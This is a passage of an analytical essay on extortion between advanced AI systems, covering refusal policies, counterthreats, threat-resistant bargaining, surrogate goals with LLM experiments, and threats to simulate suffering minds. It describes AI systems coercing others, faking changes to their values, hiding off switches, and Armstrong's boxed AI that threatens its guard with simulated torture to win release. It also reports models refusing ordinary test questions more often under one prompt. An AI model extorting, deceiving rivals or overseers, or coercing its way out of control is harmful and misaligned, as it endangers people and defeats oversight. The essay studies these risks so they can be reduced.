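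If a fraction p of such offers are genuine, and extortionists do nothing when refused, B loses an average of 50p by refusing and 10 by paying, so it does better to pay whenever p is above 20%. B would therefore keep paying until extortionists outnumbered honest traders by more than four to one. An extortionist could also turn its threat into a genuine plan, for example by building a factory that needs the planet's materials. It would then have a reason to go ahead if B refused, and B's policy would no longer deter it.

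The parties may also disagree about fairness. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, neither gets anything without a deal, and A demands 60. B thinks an even split is fair, so it sees the demand as extortion and refuses. A thinks it deserves 60, so it sees B's refusal as a threat to wreck a fair deal to get more. Each believes it is standing firm against a bully, as in Kokotajlo's case of two AGIs that define bullying differently. A rule against giving in to threats can't help them, because both are already following it.

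One proposal is to refuse unfair demands only some of the time, and to refuse more often when they are more unfair. If B accepts the demand for 60 80% of the time, A can expect 48, less than the 50 it would get by asking for an even split. If A demands only 52, B can accept 95% of the time and still leave A with slightly less than 50. Small disagreements about fairness would then seldom end in conflict. This improves on flat refusal, at least where both sides have roughly similar ideas of what is fair. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* objects that it solves the whole problem only if practically everyone adopts it. A system confident that most others will yield to an unconditional demand may still make one.

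### Counterthreats and punishment by others

A target can also increase what the threatener loses by following through. In Baumann's example, Bob gets his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. He is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat would now cost Alice $2,500 instead of $500, and Bob $11,000 instead of $10,000 (he can go into debt). The ratio of Bob's loss to Alice's falls from 20 to 4.4.

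Alice would now gain on average from her threat only if the chance of refusal was below 1,000/3,500, or about 29%, instead of two-thirds. A target that can retaliate therefore needs to refuse much less often to deter the same threatener. Bob might even punish Alice for making the threat, whether or not she carries it out.

But a counterthreat makes the outcome worse if it fails to deter. If Alice presses her button anyway, she and Bob lose $13,500 between them instead of $10,500. The counterthreat therefore reduces the average loss only if it makes it at least 22% less likely that a threat is carried out. Alice also has to believe the counterthreat, and she may doubt it, because once she has ruined Bob, he gains nothing by spending another $1,000 to hurt her. Baumann suspects that people find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion, but it isn't obvious that this would be true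 of AI systems. Preparations to retaliate can also be mistaken for preparations to attack.

A target that cares about all suffering has fewer counterthreats available, since it wouldn't want to threaten suffering in return. It could instead threaten to destroy the extortionist's resources, but this deters only an extortionist that has resources and cares about losing them. Brandt and colleagues found that casualties among terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, and attribute this to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups.

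Onlookers could punish those who make threats. Baumann argues that threats are pointless among agents who never give in and are quick to punish anyone who makes them. Suppose that ten onlookers would each spend $50 to take $150 from Alice if she threatened anybody. She would lose $1,500 by making a threat and gain at most $1,000. But each onlooker would rather save $50 and let the other nine deter her. If four of them did this, the punishment would fall to $900 and a successful threat would be profitable again.

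Onlookers who object only to suffering may ignore a threat against something that only the target values, whereas those who object to extortion itself also protect targets with unusual values. An agent that doesn't know whether it will make threats or receive them has good reason to support a norm against extortion, because extortion destroys more than it gains on average. Baumann adds that an updateless agent might refrain from extortion because it reasons that similar agents will decide as it does, and that before it knew its own position it was as likely to be a target as a threatener. However, a system that had long been much stronger than its rivals might not care what it would have wanted before it knew its strength.

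If two systems controlled everything between them, there would be no third party to punish extortion. The target could rely only on itself, unless it could divide itself into parts that protected one another. Baumann tentatively considers this possibility. If Bob became ten people with $1,000 each, Alice would have less to gain from threatening any one of them and just as much to lose if all ten retaliated. But if they failed to coordinate, she could threaten them one at a time.

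### Bargaining rules that don't reward threats

Even a peaceful settlement can reward an agent for being able to do harm. Suppose Alice and Bob agree to split equally whatever they save by her not pressing the button. Pressing it would leave her with $9,500 and him with nothing, so they save $10,500, and the equal split gives Alice $14,750 and Bob $5,250. If the button would also put Bob $10,000 in debt, the same rule would give Alice $19,750 and Bob $250. Alice therefore has an incentive to make the button as harmful to Bob as she can, even though she never presses it. The cooperative-competitive value, a game-theoretic solution for two-player games, works this way.

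The writer Diffractor has designed an alternative called the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". In the calculation, one side, picked at random, moves first and chooses an action, assuming the other will do what is best for itself. The first side can also compensate the other just enough to make it choose whatever maximizes their combined total, and it keeps the surplus. The other side then receives anything more that the two could gain by coordinating fully. Each side's share is the average of what it gets in the two possible orders.

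Under this rule, if Alice moves first, she has $10,000 if she leaves the button alone and $9,500 if she presses it, and pressing it leaves Bob with nothing to pay her. Each of them ends up with $10,000 however much damage the button could do, so she has no reason to build one.

The protection is weaker when the harm depends on what the target does. Suppose Bob has a field that is worth 100 to him and 60 to Alice, and she acquires a trap that makes the field worthless to him if he keeps it. If she moves first, she can get Bob to pay her 60 and keep the field, which leaves him with 40. If he moves first, he gets 100 and she gets nothing. The ROSE value therefore gives Alice 30 and Bob 70, although she would have had nothing without the trap. But she doesn't gain by making the trap more harmful. If keeping the field would leave Bob 1,000 worse off, she still gets 30, whereas the cooperative-competitive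 value would raise her share from 50 to 80.

A commenter on *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* called Diffractor's work on threat-resistant bargaining the most important work related to s-risks they had seen, but added that they hadn't thoroughly evaluated it. The idea is promising because it removes much of the reward for inventing worse threats, which matters a great deal if the worst threats are threats of suffering. But it assumes that the side that goes first chooses an action and can't bind itself to a plan such as "press the button unless Bob pays", which is what makes Alice dangerous in the original example. Diffractor leaves such plans out because once agents can choose them, each is tempted to threaten the other with as much harm as possible.

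The ROSE value is therefore a rule that agents might agree to follow, and Diffractor hasn't derived it from more basic assumptions about how agents behave. It also requires each side to know how much the other values every outcome. Diffractor leaves open how to extend it to agents with private information, who might exaggerate what they want to get more in return for giving it up.

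## Changing an agent's values so that threats miss what matters

Refusing a threat doesn't reduce the harm if the threatener follows through, because the target still cares about whatever the threatener attacks. Superintelligent systems could presumably change what they care about, and they could use this against extortion in two ways. A system could stop caring about what others threaten to attack, which would remove their reason to threaten it. Or it could adopt a surrogate goal and keep making concessions as before, so that others threaten to do something harmless instead.

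### No longer minding the harm

An agent usually has good reason to leave its goals alone. A system that wants paperclips would judge a switch to wanting thumbtacks by how many paperclips would result, and decide against it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) looks for exceptions, and concludes that an agent should rewrite its goals if it expects the change to serve its old goals better. (A utility function scores every outcome by how much the agent wants it.) This will rarely happen unless the agent cares how others treat it and they can see at least part of what it wants. A system far more powerful than everyone else therefore has little reason to change, but the conflict pathway assumes several systems of comparable power.

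Acting differently while keeping its goals would not always give the agent the same benefit, because others sometimes respond to the goals themselves. Miller and colleagues imagine a villain with a brain scanner who will shoot you unless your values change.

Blackmailers also respond to a target's goals, because they gain only from targets that would rather give in than suffer the harm. A target could give itself a strong dislike of giving in, which would work much like a refusal policy. It could also stop caring about the harm. Miller and colleagues suggest something like this as a defense against Pascal's mugging, in which someone threatens an astronomical punishment that they almost certainly can't carry out. If the target sees a one-in-a-trillion chance that a stranger can destroy something worth 10^15 to it, the expected loss is 1,000, and the target should hand over anything worth less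 than that. An agent that ignored improbable disasters whenever someone used them as threats would be immune.

An agent that becomes indifferent to something also stops protecting it. Suppose system B acts for people who care about suffering. It prevents 500 units of suffering a year by running its factories and computers humanely, and threats against it would cause another 100. (The numbers are invented.) If B stopped caring about suffering, nobody would have a reason to threaten it with suffering. That would avoid the 100 units, but B would also stop preventing the 500. Changing B's values this way makes sense only if threats cause most of the suffering that B could affect, and even the people who worry most about threats claim only that threats may be among the largest sources.

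B could keep more of its values with a narrower change, in which it stops minding only the suffering that someone creates in order to influence it. But B would then have to tell blackmail from honest bargaining, which is as hard here as it is for a refusal policy. Another idea, which the Center on Long-Term Risk credits to Stuart Armstrong, is to cap how bad the agent can consider any outcome. If B treated every disaster beyond 1,000 units as no worse than 1,000, an extortionist would gain nothing by threatening anything worse. However, B would do nothing to stop a disaster from growing from 1,000 units to a million.

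Others also have to see the change and believe it. A system could show them its code, or let a program they all trust read the code and report only its goals. But B would best serve its old values by convincing others that it had stopped caring about suffering while secretly continuing to prevent it. As Miller and colleagues observe, others will know this and look for evidence that is hard to fake. Others may also suspect a hidden mechanism that will later restore the old goals. If an extortionist isn't convinced and commits itself to its threat, B will refuse, the extortionist will carry out the threat, and the victims will suffer as much as if B still cared.

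A series of changes can end badly even if each one is sensible. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a system that values paperclips allies with one that values thumbtacks, and each rewrites itself to value both equally. They then meet a powerful system that values thumbtacks and wants to eliminate paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their new, mixed goals, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so both agree, and the paperclip maker ends up opposed to what it originally valued. A system that wanted to prevent suffering could, in principle, come to favor it in the same way. It could guard against this by accepting only changes that are also improvements by its earlier goals, but allies would trust it less if this made it easier to undo the changes they had relied on.

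Finally, threateners lose leverage when a target becomes indifferent to their threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that they might punish agents for making such changes, to discourage others from doing the same. They would target the agent's original goals, because the agent still cares about those when it decides whether to change.

### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal is meant to avoid this reaction by leaving the threatener no worse off. In the original proposal, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Baumann imagines a woman who wants above all to stay alive and makes herself care just as strongly that nobody creates a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Someone who would have threatened to kill her can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses his demand and he makes it, she is horrified but alive. Baumann tentatively suggests that people's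 anger at the burning of flags or holy books may work a little like this.

To see what such a goal can achieve, suppose system A demands resources worth 10 from B and threatens suffering that the people B acts for would count as a loss of 1,000. Following through would cost A 5. B gives in 90% of the time, and A always follows through if B refuses. B now adopts the surrogate goal of preventing a certain useless object, which also costs A 5 to make and which B treats as a loss of 1,000. (All the figures are invented.)

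| | A threatens suffering | A threatens to make the object |
|---|---|---|
| People's loss if B gives in (90%) | 10 | 10 |
| People's loss if B refuses and A follows through (10%) | 1,000 | 0 |
| People's average loss | 109 | 9 |
| A's average gain | 8.5 | 8.5 |

When A carries out the new threat, it spends 5 on a useless object. Under B's new goals, this is as bad as the suffering would have been, but nobody is in pain. A loses nothing by switching to the new threat. The people still lose 9 on average for each threat, so a surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion or keep resources from extortionists. They would need other measures for that.

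The target could even choose a surrogate that it would originally have welcomed. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximizer that expects to meet enemies and makes itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies then try to hurt it by making green paperclips, which it used to want. Baumann proposes a similar scheme, in which carrying out a threat would create something close to a utopia, but he considers it particularly brittle. An agent that hated utopias would also avoid creating them itself, unless it hated only those that someone created to carry out a threat.

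Surrogate goals work only against harm that an attacker inflicts because the target minds it. An attacker that wants to dismantle a planet for its materials won't accept a useless object instead.

### What makes a good surrogate

The surrogate goal shouldn't interfere with the agent's other goals. Baumann's platinum sphere meets this requirement because such spheres don't normally occur, so the woman can pursue her other goals as before. The agent could also keep the surrogate goal dormant until somebody makes a threat, but then it would have to tell threats from honest offers.

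It should also be hard to threaten the surrogate and the original goal together. If her surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a single death threat would target both. Even with an unrelated surrogate, an extortionist who wants more pressure might threaten to kill her as well as to make a sphere. Baumann therefore suggests a surrogate goal with no upper limit, such as one under which she considers larger spheres worse, so that the extortionist can increase the pressure without threatening her life.

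Baumann's most demanding requirement is "threatener-neutrality": the surrogate should make threatening the agent neither more nor less attractive. If the surrogate is harder to threaten than the original goal, extortionists will keep threatening the original. If it is much easier, they will make more threats and collect more resources. A platinum sphere of that size would weigh almost 900 kilograms, and the difficulty of making one could change with advances in mining or demand for the metal. Baumann therefore prefers a surrogate that becomes easier or harder to threaten whenever the original goal does. If the threat is to simulate suffering minds, one candidate might be a meaningless computation of the same size, since the cost of both would depend on the price of computing.

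This becomes harder when many agents care about the same thing, as they would about suffering. Suppose ten systems would each give up 10 to prevent it. A could then gain 100 from a single threat of suffering, and would lose 5 by carrying it out. If each system adopts its own surrogate, A has to make ten separate threats and would lose 50 by carrying them out, so it will prefer to threaten suffering. The systems could solve this by sharing one surrogate. But the Center on Long-Term Risk sees no obvious way for them to agree on something so arbitrary, and each might be tempted to pick a rarer surrogate that attracts fewer threats.

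### What the two sides don't know about each other

Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies two main obstacles. One is private information. A may know that making the useless object would be worse for it than B supposes, for instance because of how third parties would react. A then goes on threatening suffering, although B believes it has offered A an equally good target. B can reduce this risk by making threats against the surrogate more attractive to A than threats of suffering, but this weakens B's bargaining position.

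Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models this trade-off. Let θ_O be what A gains or loses by carrying out a threat against the original goal, and θ_S the same for the surrogate. Only A knows these values, and it threatens the surrogate if θ_S is greater than θ_O. If p is the probability that A carries out a threat and T is the harm to the original goal, the surrogate saves the target an average of

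p × T × P(θ_S > θ_O).

However, an extortionist with a cheaper threat can hold out for more. If the two sides divide the gains from agreement by the Nash solution, the target loses an average of

(α/2) × E[max(θ_S − θ_O, 0)],

where α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how credible the threat is. In other words, a fully credible extortionist collects half of whatever it saves by having a cheaper threat.

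In Baumann's example, both values follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the surrogate's average is higher by an amount μ that the target can choose. The table applies his formulas with α = 1 and p = 10%, for a small harm and a large one. (The values of α, p and T are invented.)

| Extra appeal of the surrogate (μ) | Threats that go to the surrogate | Bargaining loss | Net benefit if T is 10 | Net benefit if T is 1,000 |
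|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 | 0.22 | 49.7 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 75.4 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 | −0.10 | 91.1 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 | −0.52 | 96.8 |

Making the surrogate much more attractive leads to extra concessions, which outweigh the harm prevented when the threatened harm is small but are trivial by comparison when it is large. This supports the skeptics because a target facing a threat of astronomical suffering could justify making the surrogate very attractive. But some threats still get through (about 2% in the last row), and the model leaves out the additional threats that an easier target would invite.

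A may also be unsure how much B cares about the surrogate. In *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, Baumann (2019) models a threatener that compares how vulnerable each goal seems. In one case, A would do very badly by threatening a target who hardly cares, and would gain little extra from one who cares more than enough. Suppose A knows exactly how vulnerable the original goal is but can judge the surrogate only to within a factor of about 2.7. By Baumann's formula, the surrogate must then seem, on average, at least 2.7 times as vulnerable as the original goal before A will switch. If A can judge the surrogate only to within a factor of 7.4, it must seem about 55 times as vulnerable. Baumann says it isn't clear whether real cases would be this severe.

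The other obstacle Baumann identifies is a conflict between the requirements of credibility and non-interference. We learn what agents want largely by watching what they do. An agent that often makes an effort to avoid death evidently values survival, but an agent with a well-chosen surrogate goal doesn't act on that goal in ordinary life, so outsiders have little reason to believe the goal is real. The agent could spend resources on the surrogate goal to prove that it cares, but that would be wasteful. It would do better to make its goals open to inspection, which may be possible for advanced AI systems.

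An agent that has adopted a surrogate goal also has a reason to keep it secret, because anyone who learns of the goal can threaten it. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests announcing the change before making it. If nobody believes the announcement, extortionists threaten the original goal and the agent responds as it would have anyway, so it is no worse off.

### The temptation to bargain harder

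Once A has agreed to threaten the useless object, the people B acts for would want B to refuse every time. Refusal no longer harms them, so their average loss would fall from 9 to 0, while A would lose 5 on every threat. If A foresees this, it may reject the surrogate and keep threatening suffering. The people would then want B to give in, and A would get its 10. The danger is that each side expects the other to adapt, so they instruct B to refuse every threat while A commits itself to threatening only suffering. B would then refuse, and A would cause the suffering.

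This could happen without anybody planning it. If thousands of people sent AI systems with surrogate goals to bargain for them, those whose systems happened to refuse more often would do better, and others would copy them. With the numbers above, threatening the surrogate would no longer benefit the threatener once about 63% of the systems always refused and the rest still refused 10% of the time. By then, most of the systems would in effect have a refusal policy, with all its risks if somebody made a real threat.

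One reply is that B must commit to how often it gives in as well as which threats it takes seriously. B would first work out how it would respond if A could threaten only suffering, then respond to the surrogate threat the same way. A should not accept a weaker commitment. B also wouldn't want to bargain harder if it had adopted the surrogate goal before choosing its strategy. People could get a similar effect by hiring a negotiator whose fee depends on payoffs that count the object as a loss of 1,000.

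These replies are convincing for an isolated bargain, or for a superintelligent system that controls its own values. They are weaker when surrogate goals are common and people keep choosing and replacing their AI systems. It may then be impossible to say how tough those systems would have been if nobody had thought of surrogate goals, let alone prove it to an extortionist.

### Surrogate goals in language models

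In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) report what they believe are the first experiments on the idea. They tried to make language models treat a threat to burn money as seriously as a threat to spend the same amount on harming the user.

GPT-4 drafted 101 scenarios, which people checked and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumors about David, a restaurant owner, unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, ScamCo threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas, which the model should ignore. The model had to say whether the target should give in, and the researchers collected 20 answers to each version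 to estimate how often it would say yes.

The standard instructions told every model to yield to highly effective threats and ignore silly ones. The models needed this guidance because, in early trials, some were inclined never to give in, which would have made the task trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones.

The researchers then compared four methods:

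- **Prompting.** They explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt this one.
- **Fine-tuning.** They gave GPT-3.5 extra training on 69 of the scenarios, so that it would answer surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones, and tested it on the other 32.
- **Scaffolding.** A program called the model three times, with no memory between the calls. The model first decided whether the text contained a threat to burn money. If so, it rewrote this as the ordinary threat it stood for, and finally it answered the rewritten text as usual.
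- **Scaffolding with a trained translator.** This was the same procedure, but with a copy of GPT-3.5 that had received extra training in the rewriting step.

The calls were separate because Oesterheld and colleagues worried that a model would be less likely to give in to a threat it could identify as a surrogate, since no real harm would follow. This is a small-scale version of the temptation to bargain harder, and the program removes it by hiding the surrogate from the model when it decides.

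The main test measured how closely a model's responses to surrogate threats matched its original responses to ordinary ones. Another 1,216 scenarios tested whether the models had become too concerned about burning money when nobody was making a threat, for example if a bush fire was approaching a house with cash inside. The researchers also ran standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

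| Method | Match with ordinary threats | Change in behavior when there was no threat | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Much worse than the others | Just over 5% with written reasoning, more than 10% without | Lower scores for some models |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% | None or very small |
| Scaffolding | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model | None or very small |

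The percentages are rough conversions from the researchers' measure, the average squared change in probability. Fine-tuning and scaffolding also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, while prompting altered them. Neither fine-tuning nor scaffolding made the models more likely to give in to pointless threats, but the results for prompting varied from model to model. Fine-tuning worked better on GPT-3.5's own answers than on answers from the more capable GPT-4.

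Some of the side effects were odd. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on the ability tests, apparently because it refused to answer more often. The similarly capable GPT-4 didn't have this drop in scores, but it became far more likely to refuse when the researchers asked whether it agreed with various statements about goals and personality. Scaffolding didn't change how much the models agreed with these statements. However, GPT-3.5 refused so many of the rewriting requests that scaffolding produced usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

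Oesterheld and colleagues recommend scaffolding because it had the fewest side effects. The experiments show that a surrogate goal need not make a system behave strangely elsewhere, which was one of Baumann's main concerns. But the task was simple, since the models could only give in or refuse, and every surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart. If David could answer the rumors with his own advertising campaign, it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The researchers mention this problem, and also that an ordinary threat may draw in a third party whom the surrogate threat would not affect.

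The experiments also had no real threateners who had to choose between an ordinary threat and a surrogate one, or check that a model really had the goal, so they did not test credibility or how extortionists would adapt. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. The models were also old by the time the paper appeared, since they were fine-tuned in April 2024. A newer model may follow the simple prompt more accurately, but it may also be better at detecting that it is answering a translated threat.

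### Would both sides accept the change?

B has a clear reason to adopt a surrogate goal on its own. In the earlier example, doing so cuts its average loss, measured by its original values, from 109 to 9, which satisfies Miller and colleagues' condition for rewriting one's goals. An updateless agent could adopt a policy of responding to surrogate threats as if it cared about them, without rewriting its goals.

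Yudkowsky has objected that an agent with a surrogate goal wouldn't want to keep its new values. Once B really cares about the useless object, it has a reason to protect that goal with a further surrogate, or to delete the goal so that nobody can use the object to threaten it. A further surrogate would do no damage if the people B acts for didn't mind that one either, but deleting the goal would expose them to threats of suffering again. Baumann replies in the Center on Long-Term Risk's article that B could also make itself value keeping its new goals. He admits that it isn't clear how to do this well, because simply forbidding further changes could be a mistake if good reasons for them came up later.

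People were already writing about surrogate goals in 2017, so a mature superintelligence would almost certainly know about them. It would probably adopt one, or something better, wherever it could prove that it had done so. An early system is less likely to do this, especially if its developers have forbidden it to change its values.

A threatener that only wants resources should accept the surrogate, but if it gains equally from both threats, it has no reason to prefer the harmless one. B could give it a reason by making the object take slightly fewer resources to produce. If A needed 4 units instead of 5, its average gain would rise from 8.5 to 8.6. Alternatively, as Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, B could give in to threats against its original goals a little less often. If B gave in to threats of suffering 85% of the time instead of 90%, A's average gain from them would fall to 7.75.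 But if A ignored the surrogate out of incompetence, it would then carry out its threat of suffering in 15% of cases instead of 10%, so making the object easier to produce looks like the safer incentive.

Other threateners would have reasons not to switch to threatening the object. One that values its rival's misery wants the suffering itself. One that hopes to frighten onlookers may find that they don't care about a useless object unless they have adopted the same surrogate goal. And a threatener that rushed to commit itself before B had a surrogate goal may have bound itself specifically to causing suffering, so it can't switch to the object even if it would now prefer to.

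## Proving a threat to create suffering minds

A threatener that still prefers to threaten suffering must convince its target that it can run the minds it describes, that those minds would really suffer, and that it would run them if the target refused. Skeptics can fairly say that this is a lot to prove to a suspicious rival.

If, for illustration, B is 90% sure of the first point, 60% sure of the second and 50% sure of the third, it should multiply these and give the threat a 27% chance of being real. But when A demands 10 and threatens a loss of 1,000, as in the surrogate goal example, B should give in if that chance is above 1%. B's doubts would have to be very strong to protect it, unless it had some other reason to ignore unproven threats.

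### Threats from inside a box

Stuart Armstrong's *The AI in a box boxes you* (2010) describes an early version of such a threat. Dave guards an AI system that can communicate only through a text terminal, and he has decided not to release it. The AI tells him that unless he lets it out, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him, give each the experiences he has had in the last five minutes, and torture every copy that also refuses for a thousand subjective years. Then it asks him how sure he is that he is outside the box.

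The first part of the threat works only if Dave cares about the copies. The second might work even if he is completely selfish, because he could be one of them. Both ideas appear in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which *Superintelligence 12* (Grace, 2014) summarizes for a reading group. Bostrom calls it "mind crime" when an AI mistreats morally significant minds inside its own computations. His example is a system that simulates people to learn about human psychology and then destroys them. *Superintelligence 12* lists two other reasons to simulate minds: blackmail and making outsiders unsure whether they are simulations themselves.

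The philosopher Adam Elga examined this kind of uncertainty in his 2004 paper *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Elga imagines that Dr. Evil, safe in his moon base, receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. It says that the Force has made a duplicate of him, who is reading the same message in a replica of the base, and will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think himself equally likely to be the duplicate or the original, and so should surrender. Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that adopting a principle like this usually means confusing risk with uncertainty, because having no idea which of two people you are is different from knowing that the odds are even.

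Both stories can avoid the problem of proof by assuming an honest threatener. Elga stipulates that the Force never sends false or misleading messages, and Armstrong suggests also considering a version in which Dave knows from the AI's design that it is trustworthy. Without such a guarantee, the number of copies may matter much less. Elga's principle divides Dave's confidence only among people who exist in the same possible world. If Dave thinks there is a 1% chance that the AI has made any copies, and his own existence doesn't change that estimate, his chance of being a copy is at most 1%, whether the AI claims a million copies or a trillion. But some theories treat one's own existence as evidence that there are many people like oneself. Under those theories, even a 1% chance of a trillion copies should make Dave almost certain that he is one.

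A superintelligent system that doesn't mind its own pain would have no reason to fear being a tortured copy. The simpler part of Armstrong's threat, in which the target cares what happens to other minds, is therefore the important one for the conflict pathway.

### Whether the threatener could run the minds

This is the easiest of the three points to prove. A could let B inspect its computers, or run a harmless program of the same size on them. *Dead man's switch*, a short story about someone holding simulated minds hostage on a portable computer, shows how much such an inspection can achieve. Technical experts tell the narrator that the machine can run at most a hundred billion minds, not a trillion. Their estimate cuts the number of possible hostages by 90%, but the threat is almost as frightening.

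A could also use cryptography to produce a short mathematical proof that a program it ran gave a certain output for certain inputs. B could check the proof much faster than it could rerun the program, and without seeing A's computers. So far, producing such a proof has taken much more computing than running the program, so A might prove only a sample of its computations.

However, a proof of this sort covers a computation that A has already finished, so it doesn't show what A will do if B refuses. It also may not show how many minds A ran. If a million copies of a mind all have exactly the same experiences, the proof for each copy would look the same, so A could run one and claim a million. The proof also can't show that A ran nothing else. The threat works only if B believes that giving in would prevent the suffering, and A might create it anyway on a computer that B doesn't know about.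 *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (Saad, 2023) points out that large simulations might fit into a small space or run on machines that outsiders can't see into.

### Whether the minds would suffer

Even if B knows exactly which program A will run, it may not know whether the program would feel anything, because theories of consciousness disagree about this. Functionalists hold that a program with the right organization would be conscious on any computer. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware, so the same program might feel pain on one machine and nothing on another. A proof of what A had run would therefore settle the question only if functionalism were true and B knew which kind of organization was required.

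The philosopher Saad roughly estimates a 60% chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible if nothing halts technological progress in the next century. He considers detailed brain emulations more promising than today's architectures because they might work much like the brain processes that underlie consciousness. He isn't sure we will ever learn through research which digital systems are conscious. But he notes that digital systems could be unusually good subjects for tests of consciousness, since researchers could copy them exactly and observe and alter their inner workings more easily. Superintelligent systems might therefore know much more than we do about which systems are conscious, but greater intelligence won't help if no observation can determine this.

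B would also have to know that the experience was unpleasant. Saad warns that a superintelligent system might misjudge whether the minds inside it were having good or bad experiences. OpenAI made a loosely similar mistake when a flipped sign led it to train a version of its language model GPT-2 to make its text as negative as possible.

A could avoid most of these doubts by choosing minds that resemble ones B already regards as conscious. B presumably believes that the people it acts for can suffer, so emulations of human brains should worry it more than unfamiliar programs. A could even use living brains connected to a virtual environment, which would leave little doubt. Both options might require far more resources than simpler minds, though.

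B's doubt that the minds can feel helps potential victims only if it discourages A from making the threat. If A makes the threat anyway, B may refuse because of that doubt, and A may then run the minds. If B is right, A has used its resources without hurting anyone, but if B is wrong, the minds suffer, and they might not have if B had been less skeptical.

A benefits if B believes that the minds can suffer, whether or not they can. It might therefore run whichever convincing program needs the least computation, which could be one that imitates suffering without feeling anything. That would be fortunate, but A could also run conscious minds without believing that they are conscious. Saad gives about a 40% chance that we will do this on a large scale if large simulations with conscious minds become feasible.

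### Whether the threatener would go through with it

Once B has refused, running the minds would only leave A 5 worse off. A might still go ahead if others were watching, since a reputation for following through could help it with its next target. But if nobody can tell whether A has run the minds, running them can't affect its reputation, so A won't do it. B can foresee this, so the threat loses its force. Dave's AI is in a similar position. If he walks away and leaves it switched on, it would do better to use its limited computing power to plan another escape than to carry out torture that no one will see.

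Little has been published on this argument. Saad lists threats among the ways simulations could be catastrophic and notes that manipulative agents might run such simulations to make their threats credible, but he doesn't model the problem. Baumann's work on commitment isn't specifically about simulated minds. The replies and small models that follow are therefore largely original reasoning.

One reply is that B can't be certain A is bluffing, and might act on a small probability of a vast harm. If B is 90% sure that A can run the minds and 60% sure that they would suffer, it should give up 10 to avoid a loss of 1,000 as long as it thinks there is at least about a 2% chance that A would follow through. If the threatened loss were 1,000,000, a chance of about 0.002% would be enough. A target that reasoned like this would give in to almost anyone who described something terrible enough, and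 A would never have to create any minds. But this would attract so many bluffers that B would do better to ignore every threat that came without proof, and serious threateners would then need some way to distinguish themselves from bluffers.

A could try a demonstration by running some of the minds while B watches. This creates real suffering if the minds are conscious. It proves that A can run them and has no scruples about doing so. It is much weaker evidence that the minds suffer, because a program can scream without feeling anything, and weaker still about what A will do when B is no longer watching. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann observes that threateners want to look committed whether or not they are, so the target should consider only how strong the signal is. A demonstration is a weak signal because a bluffer would make one too. Suppose it reduces A's payoff by 0.5.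 A bluffer would accept that loss for a good chance of gaining 10. Increasing the loss doesn't help, because a serious threatener expects to gain less than a bluffer does (it will lose another 5 by carrying out the threat if B refuses) and so would give up first.

A could make its threat more convincing by handing its computers over to a successor whose goal is to run the minds if B refuses, and letting B inspect the successor. The bluffing argument would no longer apply, because the successor would run the minds even if nobody was watching. Clifton suggests that AI systems might use similar successors to enforce treaties. B would still have to check that the successor it had inspected was the one in control, and that A couldn't stop it later. B knows that A has a good reason to hide an off switch, since using one after a refusal would save A 5.

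B could also refuse to look at the proof. If a threat has no force until B has seen the proof, B is better off not seeing it. A could commit to running the minds whether or not B looks, but B would have to learn about that commitment too, and it isn't obvious how A could get a first piece of evidence to a target determined to ignore it. Refusing to look may be difficult in practice, though, because two systems that inspect each other for ordinary reasons, such as trade, could hardly avoid noticing a successor built to torture.

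### When better proof leads to more suffering

Suppose A must commit to its threat before it knows whether its proof will convince B. If the proof works, B gives A 10 units. If it fails, B refuses and A uses 5 units to run the minds. A gains on average only if its proof has more than a one-in-three chance of convincing B. The table shows what 100 threateners in A's position would do, again with invented numbers.

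| Chance that the proof convinces B | A's average gain from a threat | Threats made | Threats carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 1 | 100 | 60 |
| 70% | 5.5 | 100 | 30 |
| 95% | 9.25 | 100 | 5 |

When proof is very poor, nobody makes a threat, so the skeptics' argument is strongest here. When proof is nearly perfect, threateners collect resources almost every time and carry out few threats, although their success would probably attract other threateners. Most of the suffering occurs in between, where a proof is good enough to be worth trying but often fails to convince the target. This agrees with Clifton's warning that small improvements in credibility could make conflict more harmful. A could avoid these failures by binding itself only after B confirmed it was convinced, but B would then have a strong incentive to say it wasn't.

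Demonstrations add to these totals. If every threatener first creates a fraction d of the suffering it threatens, and later carries out a fraction r of its threats, the demonstrations cause more suffering than the executed threats whenever d is larger than r. For example, if threateners created a thousandth of the threatened suffering as a demonstration and carried out only one threat in 10,000, the demonstrations would cause ten times as much suffering as the executed threats.

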